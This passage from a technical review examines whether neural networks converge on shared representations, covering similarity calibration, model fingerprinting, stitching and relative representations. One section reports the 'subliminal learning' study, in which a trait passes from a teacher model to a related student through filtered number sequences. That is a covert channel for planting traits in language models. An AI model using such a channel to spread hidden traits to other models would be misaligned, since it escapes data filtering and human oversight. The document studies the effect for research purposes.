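Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that survives calibration as local, because it concerns near neighbours. Koepke and colleagues call the same agreement coarse, because the ten nearest of 1,024 inputs, the nearest 1%, may share only a broad category. On their view, local and global measures were both detecting the same broad overlap, so calibration did not separate real local agreement from spurious global agreement.

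Both sides have evidence on how the trend depends on neighbourhood size, and their results are easier to reconcile when that size is given as a share of the whole set.

| Neighbours counted | Size of the set | Share of the set | Does the score rise with language ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 10% | yes, but it levels off among larger models |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | yes, clearly |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1% | yes |
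| 10 | 1 million | 0.001% | no |

The first two rows come from Gröger and colleagues, who infer that improvement with scale is concentrated at the finest level. This is true within a set of 1,024, but the last two rows show no such trend at much finer levels, although the scores in the last row are so close to zero that a small trend would be hard to see. The trend is clearest in neighbourhoods of about 1%, which are local compared with the whole arrangement but coarse compared with what two image models share.

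Koepke and colleagues looked for the coarse structure in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, using long written descriptions of the photographs. They reduced each model's representations to the few directions along which the photographs varied most. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Scores between models trained on the same type of data barely fell when all the directions were included, so the additional directions were not just noise. Each type of model therefore has consistent detail that the other type does not match.

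They also expressed the agreement between image and language models as a percentage of the agreement between two image models. It was 77–85% for photographs within a single category, but only 51–58% for all the photographs together. If the two types of model agreed on categories and disagreed mainly on the details inside them, the percentage should be lower within categories. The ImageNet results support the claim that the shared structure is limited, but they don't show that the missing part is only the finest detail.

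### Which inputs are related, and how closely

Gröger et al. compared near neighbours using a measure that ignores distances, but compared the whole arrangement mostly using measures that depend on distances. You et al. point out that the two kinds of measure therefore differ in two ways. The trend might have faded under the second kind because those measures covered the whole arrangement, or because they required models to agree on distances. To tell these explanations apart, You et al. needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

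They used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through intermediate inputs. With 1,024 inputs there are 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the six-animal toy case, both networks have the same tree, a chain running from wolf to dog, cat, salmon, squid and jellyfish. The tree score is therefore 1, even though the neighbour score is only 0.75. The link lengths differ considerably between the networks. The longest link is between cat and salmon in network A, and between salmon and squid in network B.

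Using the same 204 pairs of models, You and colleagues found that the tree score, like the neighbour score, generally rose with model size after calibration. The two scores ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.968. The researchers conclude that models are converging on which inputs are related across the whole arrangement, not only among neighbours.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the two scores are defined in overlapping ways. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its single nearest neighbour. With 1,024 inputs, these links make up at least half the tree. Two models that match on nearest neighbours will therefore share many links even if they arrange the larger groups differently.

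Koepke and colleagues report in passing a result that better supports the conclusion of You and colleagues. RSA, like CKA, covers the whole arrangement, but it ignores the sizes of the distances. Among the 19 original language models, calibrated RSA still followed language ability quite closely, with an R² of 0.60 on HellaSwag and 0.69 on Wikitext. For calibrated CKA, which depends on the sizes, the figures were 0.21 and 0.32. This suggests that You and colleagues are right about the older models, and that calibration mainly weakened agreement on the sizes of the distances. But the newer models did not continue the RSA trend either.

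You and colleagues then applied their distance-sensitive credit rule to both scores. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% disagreement removes about 60% of the credit, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. Some loss is automatic, because a stricter rule penalises every mismatch more. The more informative finding is that the rise in similarity with model size also flattened for both scores. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and language models.

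A difference between near neighbours and the whole arrangement reappeared at the strictest setting, where about 90% of the image and language pairs still beat chance on the neighbour score, compared with 40% on the tree score. So the distinction Gröger and colleagues drew has some basis, though it matters less than the difference between agreeing on relations and agreeing on distances.

You et al. acknowledge that a spanning tree captures only one aspect of the arrangement. They also used the usual 1,024 pictures and captions, so the objection about sparse comparison sets applies to their results too. With a million inputs, each link in the tree would depend on much finer distinctions, and image and language models might share few of them.

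### Agreement within one type of data

Representations are far more similar between two image models, or between two language models, than between an image model and a language model. Koepke and colleagues measured this with calibrated scores. When language models were given the same long descriptions of the Wikipedia pictures, pairs of them had RSA scores between 0.92 and 0.99, including pairs from different families. Scores between language models and the image model DINOv2 on the same material rose with the length of the descriptions but levelled off at about 0.64.

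For image models, RSA on the ImageNet photographs was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Koepke and colleagues count the latter as a comparison across families, but the two models are closely related, since DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. The neighbour scores of image models varied more, from 0.48 to 0.68 when the set held one photograph per category. With twenty photographs per category, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because every model could choose all ten neighbours from the same category. Image models therefore agree partly because they group photographs into the same categories, and they agree less when the test requires finer distinctions. Even the lowest of these neighbour scores is three times the best score between image and language models.

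This gap bears on the suggestion that image and language models differ only because captions omit information. Longer descriptions did raise alignment, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, even though the descriptions ran to several paragraphs. Alignment was then still well below the level between two image models. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two types of model organise the same information differently. That is a reasonable inference, but some of the remaining gap could still come from missing information that more words of the same kind do not supply. Two language models reading the same description receive the same input, whereas even a very long description leaves out some of what is in a picture.

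High agreement within one type of data also appears outside language and images. Researchers at Imperial College London found it among the seven materials models they compared. Like the scores above, this finding describes the level of similarity.

The trend within one type of data is much less certain. The three studies that re-examined the hypothesis in 2026 calibrated the trend only between different types of data. The main evidence within one type is still the uncalibrated comparison of 78 image models. Chance adds little to the neighbour score, so calibration might not change that result much, but nobody has shown this. Older evidence is weaker. Huh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, which found that larger image networks were more alike than smaller ones, but that study used CKA, and network width inflates CKA scores.

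Two of the 2026 studies come close to running the missing test. Gröger and colleagues calculated calibrated CKA for pairs of image models of different widths, but their aim was to check that the correction grows with width, which it does. Koepke and colleagues found that, among six pairs of image models, the calibrated neighbour score was highest for pairs from the same family and lowest for pairs that involved small models or different families. This is consistent with larger models being more alike, but six pairs are too few to separate the effect of size from that of family.

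### What a survey can establish

Surveys so far support two groups fairly well, one of image models and one of language models, with high agreement within each. Support for a wider group containing both is much weaker. Members of this wider group share broad relations among inputs but not distances or fine distinctions. CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions together, lies between the image and language groups.

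A survey can also test whether a finding carries over to new models, which matters for deciding whether a group is projectable. The 36 newer language models aligned with the image model DINOv2 about as well as the best of the older ones, so the level of alignment in the 2024 results carried over, but the upward trend mostly did not.

A large number of pairs can make a survey's evidence look stronger than it is. The 204 pairs of image and language models come from 29 models, and the 12 language models come from just three families. If one family has an unusual feature, it affects dozens of pairs. Models in a family also share their developers' choices of data and design, so including more sizes of the same model adds little evidence about whether unrelated models agree.

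The main limitation of a survey is that it can't show why models are alike. Developers change many things at once between models. A stronger language model usually has more weights and more training text than a weaker one, and its text probably overlaps more with that of its competitors. Its developers may also have copied methods that worked elsewhere. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the hardware available to them may also make models more alike. Any of these could make strong models similar even if competence itself had no effect. Calibration can't rule them out, because it corrects only for chance. To find the cause, researchers have to train networks that differ in one respect at a time and see which changes make them more or less alike.

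## Experiments on what makes models similar

If shared data, shared design or common descent accounts for all the similarity between models, grouping them by learned structure adds nothing to grouping them by those factors. Experiments that change one factor at a time can test this.

### Random starting weights

In the experiments with the smallest change, researchers train one design several times on the same data and task, varying only the random starting weights. The similarity of the resulting networks gives a rough ceiling for other comparisons, because models that also differ in data or design should seldom be more alike.

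Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared ten copies of a ten-layer image network in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another, as measured by linear CKA, was the one in the same position 99.3% of the time. Networks with different starting weights therefore go through much the same stages in the same order. The test is lenient, though, because the matching layer only has to score higher than the other nine.

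Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, also varied only the starting weights. They found substantial differences in the middle and later layers of networks that classified images about equally well. The relations between whole categories were mostly similar across networks, but the arrangement of individual pictures within a category differed. Some of the fine-grained differences between real models may therefore come from random starting weights alone.

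Wider networks seem to learn representations that depend less on their starting weights. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) cites two earlier studies in which copies of a network trained from different starting weights were more similar when the network was wider, as mathematical work on infinitely wide networks predicts. Both studies used similarity measures that width can inflate, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

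### Shared data and shared tasks

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data two networks shared in some experiments, and how much of the task they shared in others. They then calculated the mutual information between this overlap and the networks' similarity, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score, with 0 meaning not at all.

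| What the researchers varied | Mutual information with similarity |
|---|---|
| Data overlap | 0.360 |
| Task overlap | 0.566 |
| Both together | 0.747 |

By mutual information, task overlap mattered more than data overlap, and the two together mattered most. But mutual information measures how regular a relationship is, so a small, very regular rise in similarity can score higher than a large, erratic one. Sharing half the training pictures is also not directly comparable to sharing half the task, so the ranking could depend on how much the researchers varied each kind of overlap.

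The final version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, is more cautious, reporting clear evidence for image and language classifiers but weaker trends for models that generate text. Nearly all the language models in the surveys learned by predicting the next piece of a text. This shared task could explain much of the high agreement among them, but the evidence from the text-generation experiments is too weak to show whether it does.

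The final version also tests adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Those made for one image model were more likely to fool another if the two had similar representations. This is some evidence that representational similarity is projectable, because it helps to predict a weakness that the similarity score doesn't measure.

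The amount of training data matters as well as its overlap between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares language models with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. The two kinds agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, as error usually does in estimates from limited samples. A word 100 times rarer would then have ten times as much noise. On the paper's interpretation, scarce data obscures a structure that models would otherwise share. But common words also appear in many of the same stock phrases across models' training data, so greater overlap could produce a similar pattern.

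### Training objective

A model's objective is the quantity that training optimizes. Image models are useful for studying how the objective affects similarity because developers train them with several different objectives. Supervised models learn from human labels to sort photographs into categories. Self-supervised models learn without labels, for instance by giving similar representations to two crops of the same photograph. Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions.

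Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 image models on 23 sets of pictures to test whether the pattern of similarity on one set holds on another. For example, if DINOv2 is more like model B than model C on photographs of everyday objects, is the same true for flowers or slides of tissue? They calculated linear CKA for every pair of models on each set, then correlated the scores from one set with those from another. The average correlation was 0.756, so the scores on one set account for a little over half the variation in the scores on another (0.756² ≈ 0.57).

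The training objective mattered most of the four model characteristics examined. Self-supervised models had the most consistent pattern of similarity across sets of pictures, and supervised models the least. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or data. Consistency was slightly higher among models of similar size, and transformers and convolutional networks (an older design for images) did not differ significantly.

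This was a survey of existing models, so some of the apparent effect of the objective could come from the data. Only image-text models had learned from the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was supervised. But Li and colleagues trained their own networks and also found that the task mattered more than the data, so the result is less likely to be due only to which models developers have released.

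The survey also found that whether good models have similar representations depends on the dataset. On narrow collections, such as photographs of flowers, any two models that performed well had similar representations. On ImageNet, which contains many kinds of object and scene, many pairs performed well with dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied pictures offer more contextual clues, so a model can succeed in more than one way. If so, good performance makes models similar only to the extent that a task has few good solutions.

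### Modality and shared information

The surveys left two possible explanations for the weak agreement between image and language models. Pictures and captions may contain different information, or the two types of model may organise the same information differently. Researchers can't fully tell these explanations apart with real pictures, because nobody knows exactly what a caption leaves out.

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, created artificial data in which they controlled both. Each item came in two forms, standing in for two types of data:

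x₁ = [x_r, x_u1]

x₂ = φ([x_r, x_u2])

Here x_r is information that both forms contain, while x_u1 and x_u2 are each unique to one form. The function φ scrambles the second form reversibly, so it looks different but loses no information. The researchers trained separate networks on the two forms to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of features. They varied how many of those features were unique to one form and compared the networks with CKA.

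The maximum similarity between networks fell as unique information increased, regardless of how much φ scrambled the data. When the label depended only on shared information, deeper networks could compensate for the scrambling and became more similar to the networks trained on the other form. When much of the information was unique, adding layers still improved performance but no longer reliably raised similarity. Better performance therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, even when researchers know exactly what the two networks have in common.

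They also repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of image and language models, but damaged the data by deleting a percentage of the characters in the captions and replacing a percentage of the pixels with noise. Better language models still aligned more closely with DINOv2 at 5% damage, but that correlation disappeared at 25% and 45%. This is weaker evidence than the artificial data, because deleting letters doesn't add information unique to the text. The misspelt captions are also unlike most of the language models' training text, which could itself lower alignment.

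A third set of experiments used real datasets for tasks that combine sight, sound and text. The researchers trained transformers of various depths on each type of data and measured how performance correlated with alignment to networks trained on another type.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation of alignment with performance |
|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | recognising a digit from a picture or a recording | 0.94 to 0.97 |
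| MUStARD | detecting sarcasm | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| MOSI | judging sentiment | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| URFUNNY | detecting humour | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MOSEI | recognising emotions | −0.37 to −0.15 |

A picture of a seven and a recording of someone saying "seven" both identify the digit, so networks that identify digits well from either one learn much the same distinctions. With sarcasm, tone of voice may carry information that a transcript leaves out, so a model that learns to use tone can get better at detecting sarcasm without becoming more similar to a model that reads transcripts.

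These results support the explanation that pictures and captions contain different information, but they don't exclude the other explanation. They also make it risky to extend the 2024 findings to other pairs of data types, since captions were a favourable case. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hadgi and colleagues that found weaker alignment for models trained only on three-dimensional shapes, unless the researchers carefully chose which part of each representation to compare.

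### Architecture and the untrained control

Design alone might make representations similar, so the natural control is to compare untrained networks of the same designs on the same inputs. If the trained networks have a similarity score of 0.6 and the untrained ones have a score of 0.5, most of the similarity may come from the design and the inputs.

Kornblith and colleagues included a control of this kind. They trained networks on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have no categories in common. The early layers of networks trained on one collection closely resembled those of networks trained on the other, and were much less similar to those of untrained networks. This shows that the similarity in those layers required training, but not the same pictures or categories. However, both collections come from a single larger one, so their pictures probably share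 many visual features, such as how people frame an object.

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Ciernik and colleagues found that it had little effect on whether similarity patterns held across datasets, but they cite a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues that gave it a central role. Raghu and colleagues asked a different question, comparing transformers with convolutional networks layer by layer, whereas Ciernik and colleagues took one representation from each model, usually from near the output. Two architectures could process an image in different ways and still end with similar representations. Li and colleagues varied data overlap and task overlap but not architecture, so their results don't address this question.

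Some differences between designs may also be superficial. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, subtracting each model's average representation and scaling every representation to the same length consistently raised agreement between models. Models therefore differ partly by a shift that is the same for every input and so carries no information about how the inputs relate to one another.

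### Fingerprints and family trees

Common descent can produce much stronger similarity than any of these factors, and developers have used this to detect copying. Some companies have claimed to have trained a language model themselves when they had fine-tuned someone else's, which may break the original's licence. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this that doesn't require access to the suspect model's training records.

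The test calculates CKA between the two models' representations of the same texts. Zhang and colleagues used 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, and took Meta's Llama-2-7b as the original. Models derived from it had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, while unrelated models of about the same size, including Mistral-7b and Qwen-1.5-7b, averaged 0.24. Layer 18 alone was enough to tell derived models from unrelated ones, with scores of 0.997 and 0.222. The researchers did not calibrate the scores, and 200 inputs are very few for layers with thousands of neurons. But the unrelated models went through the same procedure and scored low, so chance can't explain the derived models' high scores.

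The fingerprint also survives heavy alteration. Related models were still recognisable after further training on up to 700 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the roughly 2 trillion originally used to train Llama 2. They were also recognisable after developers removed up to 90% of their weights or merged them with other models.

The score of 0.24 between unrelated language models is far below the RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 that Koepke and colleagues found, even between model families. Differences in the measures and inputs could explain the gap. CKA, unlike RSA, is sensitive to the sizes of distances. Koepke and colleagues used long descriptions of varied pictures, while Zhang and colleagues used short questions and answers. Unrelated language models can therefore agree closely on the broad order of similarities between inputs but differ in ways that another measure detects.

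Zhang and colleagues first tried a test that is less informative about shared structure. They trained a classifier on Llama-2-7b's activations to tell true answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on the activations of derived models but only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on those of unrelated models. The classifier relies on particular neurons, so it would also fail on a copy of Llama with its neurons reordered. Its failure on unrelated models therefore doesn't show that they represent truth differently.

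Models from the same family also write similar text. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted methods that biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees from genes. It treated each prompt as a gene and a model's continuations as the variants of that gene in a population. Two models are closer the more often they continue prompts in the same ways, with similar frequencies, and an algorithm builds a tree from these distances. Because the method needs only outputs, the study could include 45 closed models as well as 111 open ones. The trees matched the known relationships between models satisfactorily.

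The same distances also predicted how well models performed on standard tests. This makes the trees harder to interpret as ancestry, because unrelated models with similar abilities may also write similar continuations. A model trained on an unrelated model's outputs could also appear to be descended from it. A branching tree also can't naturally represent a model made by merging two others.

REEF and PhyloLM show that models related by descent are more similar than language models are in general. They also show that a model's starting point continues to matter through extensive later training. If training pulled every model strongly towards one representation, related models should become harder to distinguish from unrelated ones as training continued. Zhang and colleagues did not see this in the fingerprints they tested, although their texts and measure may pick up differences that have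 little to do with what the models know.

### A trait that passes between relatives

Descent from the same model also affects what one model can learn from another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12% of the time, and the student did so more than 60% of the time. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

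The preference for owls did not reliably pass from one OpenAI model to a differently initialised one trained on numbers the first had produced. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues report that, according to an OpenAI developer, these two began from the same initial weights. So the numbers seem to affect only a model whose weights closely match the teacher's, rather than containing a hidden message about owls that any capable reader could find.

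Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about small changes to the weights. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change, Δ. For any input, including a request for numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to imitate that output moves its weights by approximately

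ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the student's change by the teacher's, weight by weight, and add up the products:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The result is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves in a direction that partly matches the teacher's change, or at worst is unrelated to it, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. If the student had started with different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, so the expression would no longer be a square and the step could as easily lead away from the trait as toward it.

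The theorem covers a single small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it helps explain the result but doesn't prove that it must occur. A small experiment with images of handwritten digits supports the explanation. The researchers gave a network three extra outputs unrelated to the digits and trained it to recognise digits with its ordinary outputs. They then trained a student to imitate only the three extra outputs on images of noise, and the student recognised more than half of the real digits. This worked only if the student had started with the same weights as its teacher.

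Unrelated models may have similar representations even though traits don't pass between them through subliminal learning. The theorem concerns individual weights, while similarity measures are designed to ignore how a network's neurons are arranged. A network with its neurons reordered has a CKA of 1 with the original, yet it might still fail to pick up the trait because the two networks' weights no longer correspond one to one. Subliminal learning can therefore identify closely related models, but it can't show how much structure unrelated models share.

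### How independent today's models are

Most research on convergence sets a low bar for independence, counting two models as independent if they began from separate starting weights and neither copied the other's. Li and colleagues point out that many large models were trained on the same sources, including Wikipedia, collections of books and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two companies that filter the same archive by similar rules may end up with much of the same text, even without sharing data. Most language models also share a design and a training task.

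Models can also learn from one another's outputs and still count as independent under the usual definition. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an existing one. Meta distilled the smaller versions of DINOv2 from the largest, so agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 is little evidence that separate learners reach the same result. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own model, R1. Each of these derives from one earlier model through its weights and from another through its training text. Developers probably also copy earlier models less deliberately whenever they train on web pages that contain those models' text.

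An image model and a language model usually differ in training data and objective, so copying is unlikely to explain why their representations agree, but this agreement is also the weakest. Language models agree with each other much more strongly, but their training also has the most in common. No comparison of existing systems shows both strong similarity and clear independence, except perhaps the one between materials models, whose published training data could also overlap.

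### How to test independence properly

A better test would be to train new networks with combinations of factors that developers wouldn't normally choose. Two architectures, two objectives and two collections of photographs from different sources, with no pictures in common, would give eight combinations. Training three networks for each combination, from different starting weights, would give 24 networks and 276 pairs.

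| What the two networks share | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Architecture, objective and data | 24 |
| Any two of these | 108 |
| Any one of these | 108 |
| None of these | 36 |

Researchers would compare the 36 pairs with nothing in common, which are the most important, with untrained pairs of the same architectures, using the same pictures and calibrated scores. If the trained pairs scored no higher, the similarity among ordinary models would be largely due to shared design, objective and data. If they scored far higher, and nearly as high as the 24 pairs that differed only in starting weights, shared learned structure would be a good explanation. The pairs that share one or two factors would show how much each factor adds and whether some matter only in combination.

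Several further checks would guard against the problems in earlier work. The researchers should use more than one similarity measure and a large set of test pictures, because agreement can fade when there are more pictures to choose neighbours from. They should also include some networks known to be related, such as a fine-tuned copy and a distilled one, to see how much a hidden connection would raise the score. They should not treat the 276 pairs as independent evidence, since each network appears in 23 of them. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would test for convergence, and predicting the scores of a third architecture in advance would test whether the result carries over to new models.

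Two photograph collections with no pictures in common could still show the same kinds of object from the same kinds of angle. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity comes from the world itself, but people's habits in photographing the world could have the same effect. Researchers could partly address this by replacing one collection with pictures that no person framed, such as frames from cameras fixed to vehicles or animals. Language has no equivalent, because all text was written by people or by models. Researchers could separate two bodies of text by website or by language and remove copied passages, but the writers would still have much in common. Researchers would also have to rely mainly on older text to avoid the output of recent models, which limits how large an independent language model they could train.

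## Exchanging parts and matching features between models

Researchers have joined pieces of different networks to test whether one model can use another's representations. They have also matched individual neurons, features and circuits to look for working parts that models share. Similarity scores don't show either of these things.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general test. It works as follows:

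1. Train two networks, A and B, separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Keep B's layers up to a chosen point and A's layers after that point.
3. Put a small new layer, the stitching layer, between them.
4. Train only the stitching layer, usually on A's task.
5. Measure the combined network's error on new inputs.

The result is a stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the combined network − error of A

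If B's early layers supply everything A's later layers need, the penalty is close to zero. It is negative if the combined network performs better than A.

The stitching layer is needed because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two image networks without one, the combination got more than 99% of pictures wrong. But a powerful stitching layer could learn the whole task by itself, so good results wouldn't show that the two networks' representations are compatible. Researchers therefore keep the layer simple, usually linear, so that it can do little more than reorder, rescale and mix the incoming activations.

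Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image network that misclassified 43% of photographs in ImageNet. The replacements came from three other networks of similar design, trained on ImageNet, photographs of places, or both. The table shows the combined network's error.

| AlexNet layers replaced | Donor trained on ImageNet | Donor trained on both | Donor trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
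| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first layer was fully interchangeable whatever photographs the donor was trained on. The fifth was much less interchangeable, particularly when the donor was trained only on photographs of places. Even then, the error was 65%, which is far better than guessing among a thousand categories.

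Bansal and colleagues found closer matches between networks of the same design. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights could be joined at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. The same held when the networks had learned from separate sets of pictures. Networks trained with and without human labels could also exchange layers, with up to about 5 points of extra error. When the researchers used the early layers of an untrained network as a control, the extra error was high, especially for joins late in the network, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task.

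Stitching can succeed where a similarity score is low. In one comparison of networks trained with and without labels, the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers. Bansal and colleagues explain that CKA counts every neuron, including useless ones. Adding a thousand neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other networks, but a stitching layer can ignore them. Stitching is less likely to fail where the similarity score is high. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA.

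Bansal and colleagues take their results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations and better networks learn better versions of them. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. If the scenario is right, layers from a better network should improve a weaker one, and they found that this happened. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round.

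### How stitching can mislead

A successful stitch is supposed to show that two networks capture similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with networks they had trained to use different information.

The researchers used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main set, each digit always had its own colour, so a network could identify it from either shape or colour. They trained one network on altered pictures in which only shape predicted the right answer, and another on pictures in which only colour did. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later layers with a stitching layer trained on the main set. The combination was more accurate than the shape network alone wherever they made the join, so the two networks were fully compatible by the usual standard.

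The colour network might have passed on information about shape without using it, so Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined it to one trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on only the colour patches, so there were no shapes to pass on. The combination scored 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. They then replaced the first network with ten random lists of numbers, one for each digit, and made thousands of slightly different copies of each. These also stitched successfully.

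Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the representations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can generally move ten cluster centres to any ten positions in a space with many dimensions, so the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a position that the receiving network classifies as a particular digit, regardless of what the cluster represents. In line with this explanation, accuracy fell when the researchers added enough noise to blur the clusters. They could also stitch a network to itself so that it classified each digit as the next one up.

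Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these later experiments depart from ordinary stitching, because the stitching layer learns a different task from the one the receiving network was trained on. The clustering explanation also fits some combinations better than others. The next table gives the accuracy of two combinations whose parts have no obvious subject matter in common. One feeds clustered noise into a network trained on ImageNet. The other feeds photographs from ten ImageNet categories through an image network and into a network trained to recognise ten birds by their song.

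| Position of the join | Noise into ImageNet network | Photographs into birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 5% | 15% |
| Before block 2 | 4% | 19% |
| Before block 3 | 97% | 25% |
| Before block 4 | 100% | 46% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 76% |
| Before the final classifier | 100% | 88% |
| Receiving network on its own task | 76% | 78% |

Because late joins worked and early ones failed, the criticism applies most strongly to late layers, where networks have already sorted their inputs into categories. It does less damage to Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that the first two layers are interchangeable, because those layers do not yet separate dogs from ships. It still applies to early layers to some extent, since the colour patches stitched successfully at every layer of the digit network, and Smith and colleagues note that some of the early joins in the table might have worked with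 longer training.

Their results also cast doubt on using stitching to show that one representation is better than another. Joining a network to itself through a stitching layer raised its accuracy, so the layer adds some processing of its own. Colour layers improved the shape network, and shape layers improved the colour network at some joins, but the two representations can't both be better than each other. Some of the gain that Bansal and colleagues attributed to more data or greater width may have come from the stitching layer.

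*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to ordinary stitching overlooking invariances, the changes in an input that leave a model's response the same. For example, a network that classifies by shape is invariant to a change of background colour, unlike one that classifies by colour. The paper also criticises two ways of training the stitching layer. Training it to produce correct final answers is too lenient, because the layer can exploit quirks in the receiving network. Training it to reproduce the receiving network's activations at the join is too strict, because some of those activations don't matter to later layers. The paper instead proposes training the combined network to reproduce the receiving network's activations from the join up to the second-to-last layer.

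### Relative representations

The stitching layer causes trouble because it can learn. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found a way to do without it. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar it is to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ)))

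Here e(x) is the network's ordinary representation of input x, a₁ to aₘ are the anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotating or rescaling all the representations together leaves r(x) unchanged. The list r(x) has one number per anchor, however many neurons the network has.

For example, with "wolf" and "jellyfish" as anchors, the two-neuron and three-neuron toy networks from earlier sections both produce lists of two numbers.

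| Input | Network A: wolf, jellyfish | Network B: wolf, jellyfish |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00, 0.23 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| squid | 0.35, 0.99 | 0.15, 0.98 |
| salmon | 0.64, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.14 |

Suppose a classifier trained on network A learns to label an animal as marine if its second number is larger than its first. Applied to network B without further training, it gets the dog and the squid right, but it gets the salmon wrong because B groups salmon with the other vertebrates.

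Moschella and colleagues did much the same with real models. They trained classifiers on one language model's relative representations, then tested them on another's. The models were two versions of BERT and two related designs. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, as percentages.

| Task | Same model, relative | Different model, ordinary | Different model, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
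| Type of question | 88 | 21 | 76 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97 | 7 | 80 |
| Positive or negative review | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| Exact star rating | 49 | 19 | 33 |

Ordinary representations were useless to a different model, but relative ones preserved most of the performance on three of the four tasks. The loss was proportionally largest for exact star ratings, which need the finest distinctions. The encyclopedia result varied widely between runs.

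Differences in architecture made the exchange harder. The researchers classified ImageNet photographs using three vision transformers and RexNet, a convolutional network. With their own classifiers, three of the four models scored between 73 and 79, and the fourth, a transformer with some convolutional layers, scored 82. Scores fell to between 45 and 62 when classifiers were swapped between transformers, and to between 31 and 53 when the swap involved RexNet. Some of RexNet's drop may come from the method, because its representations had more dimensions than there were anchors.

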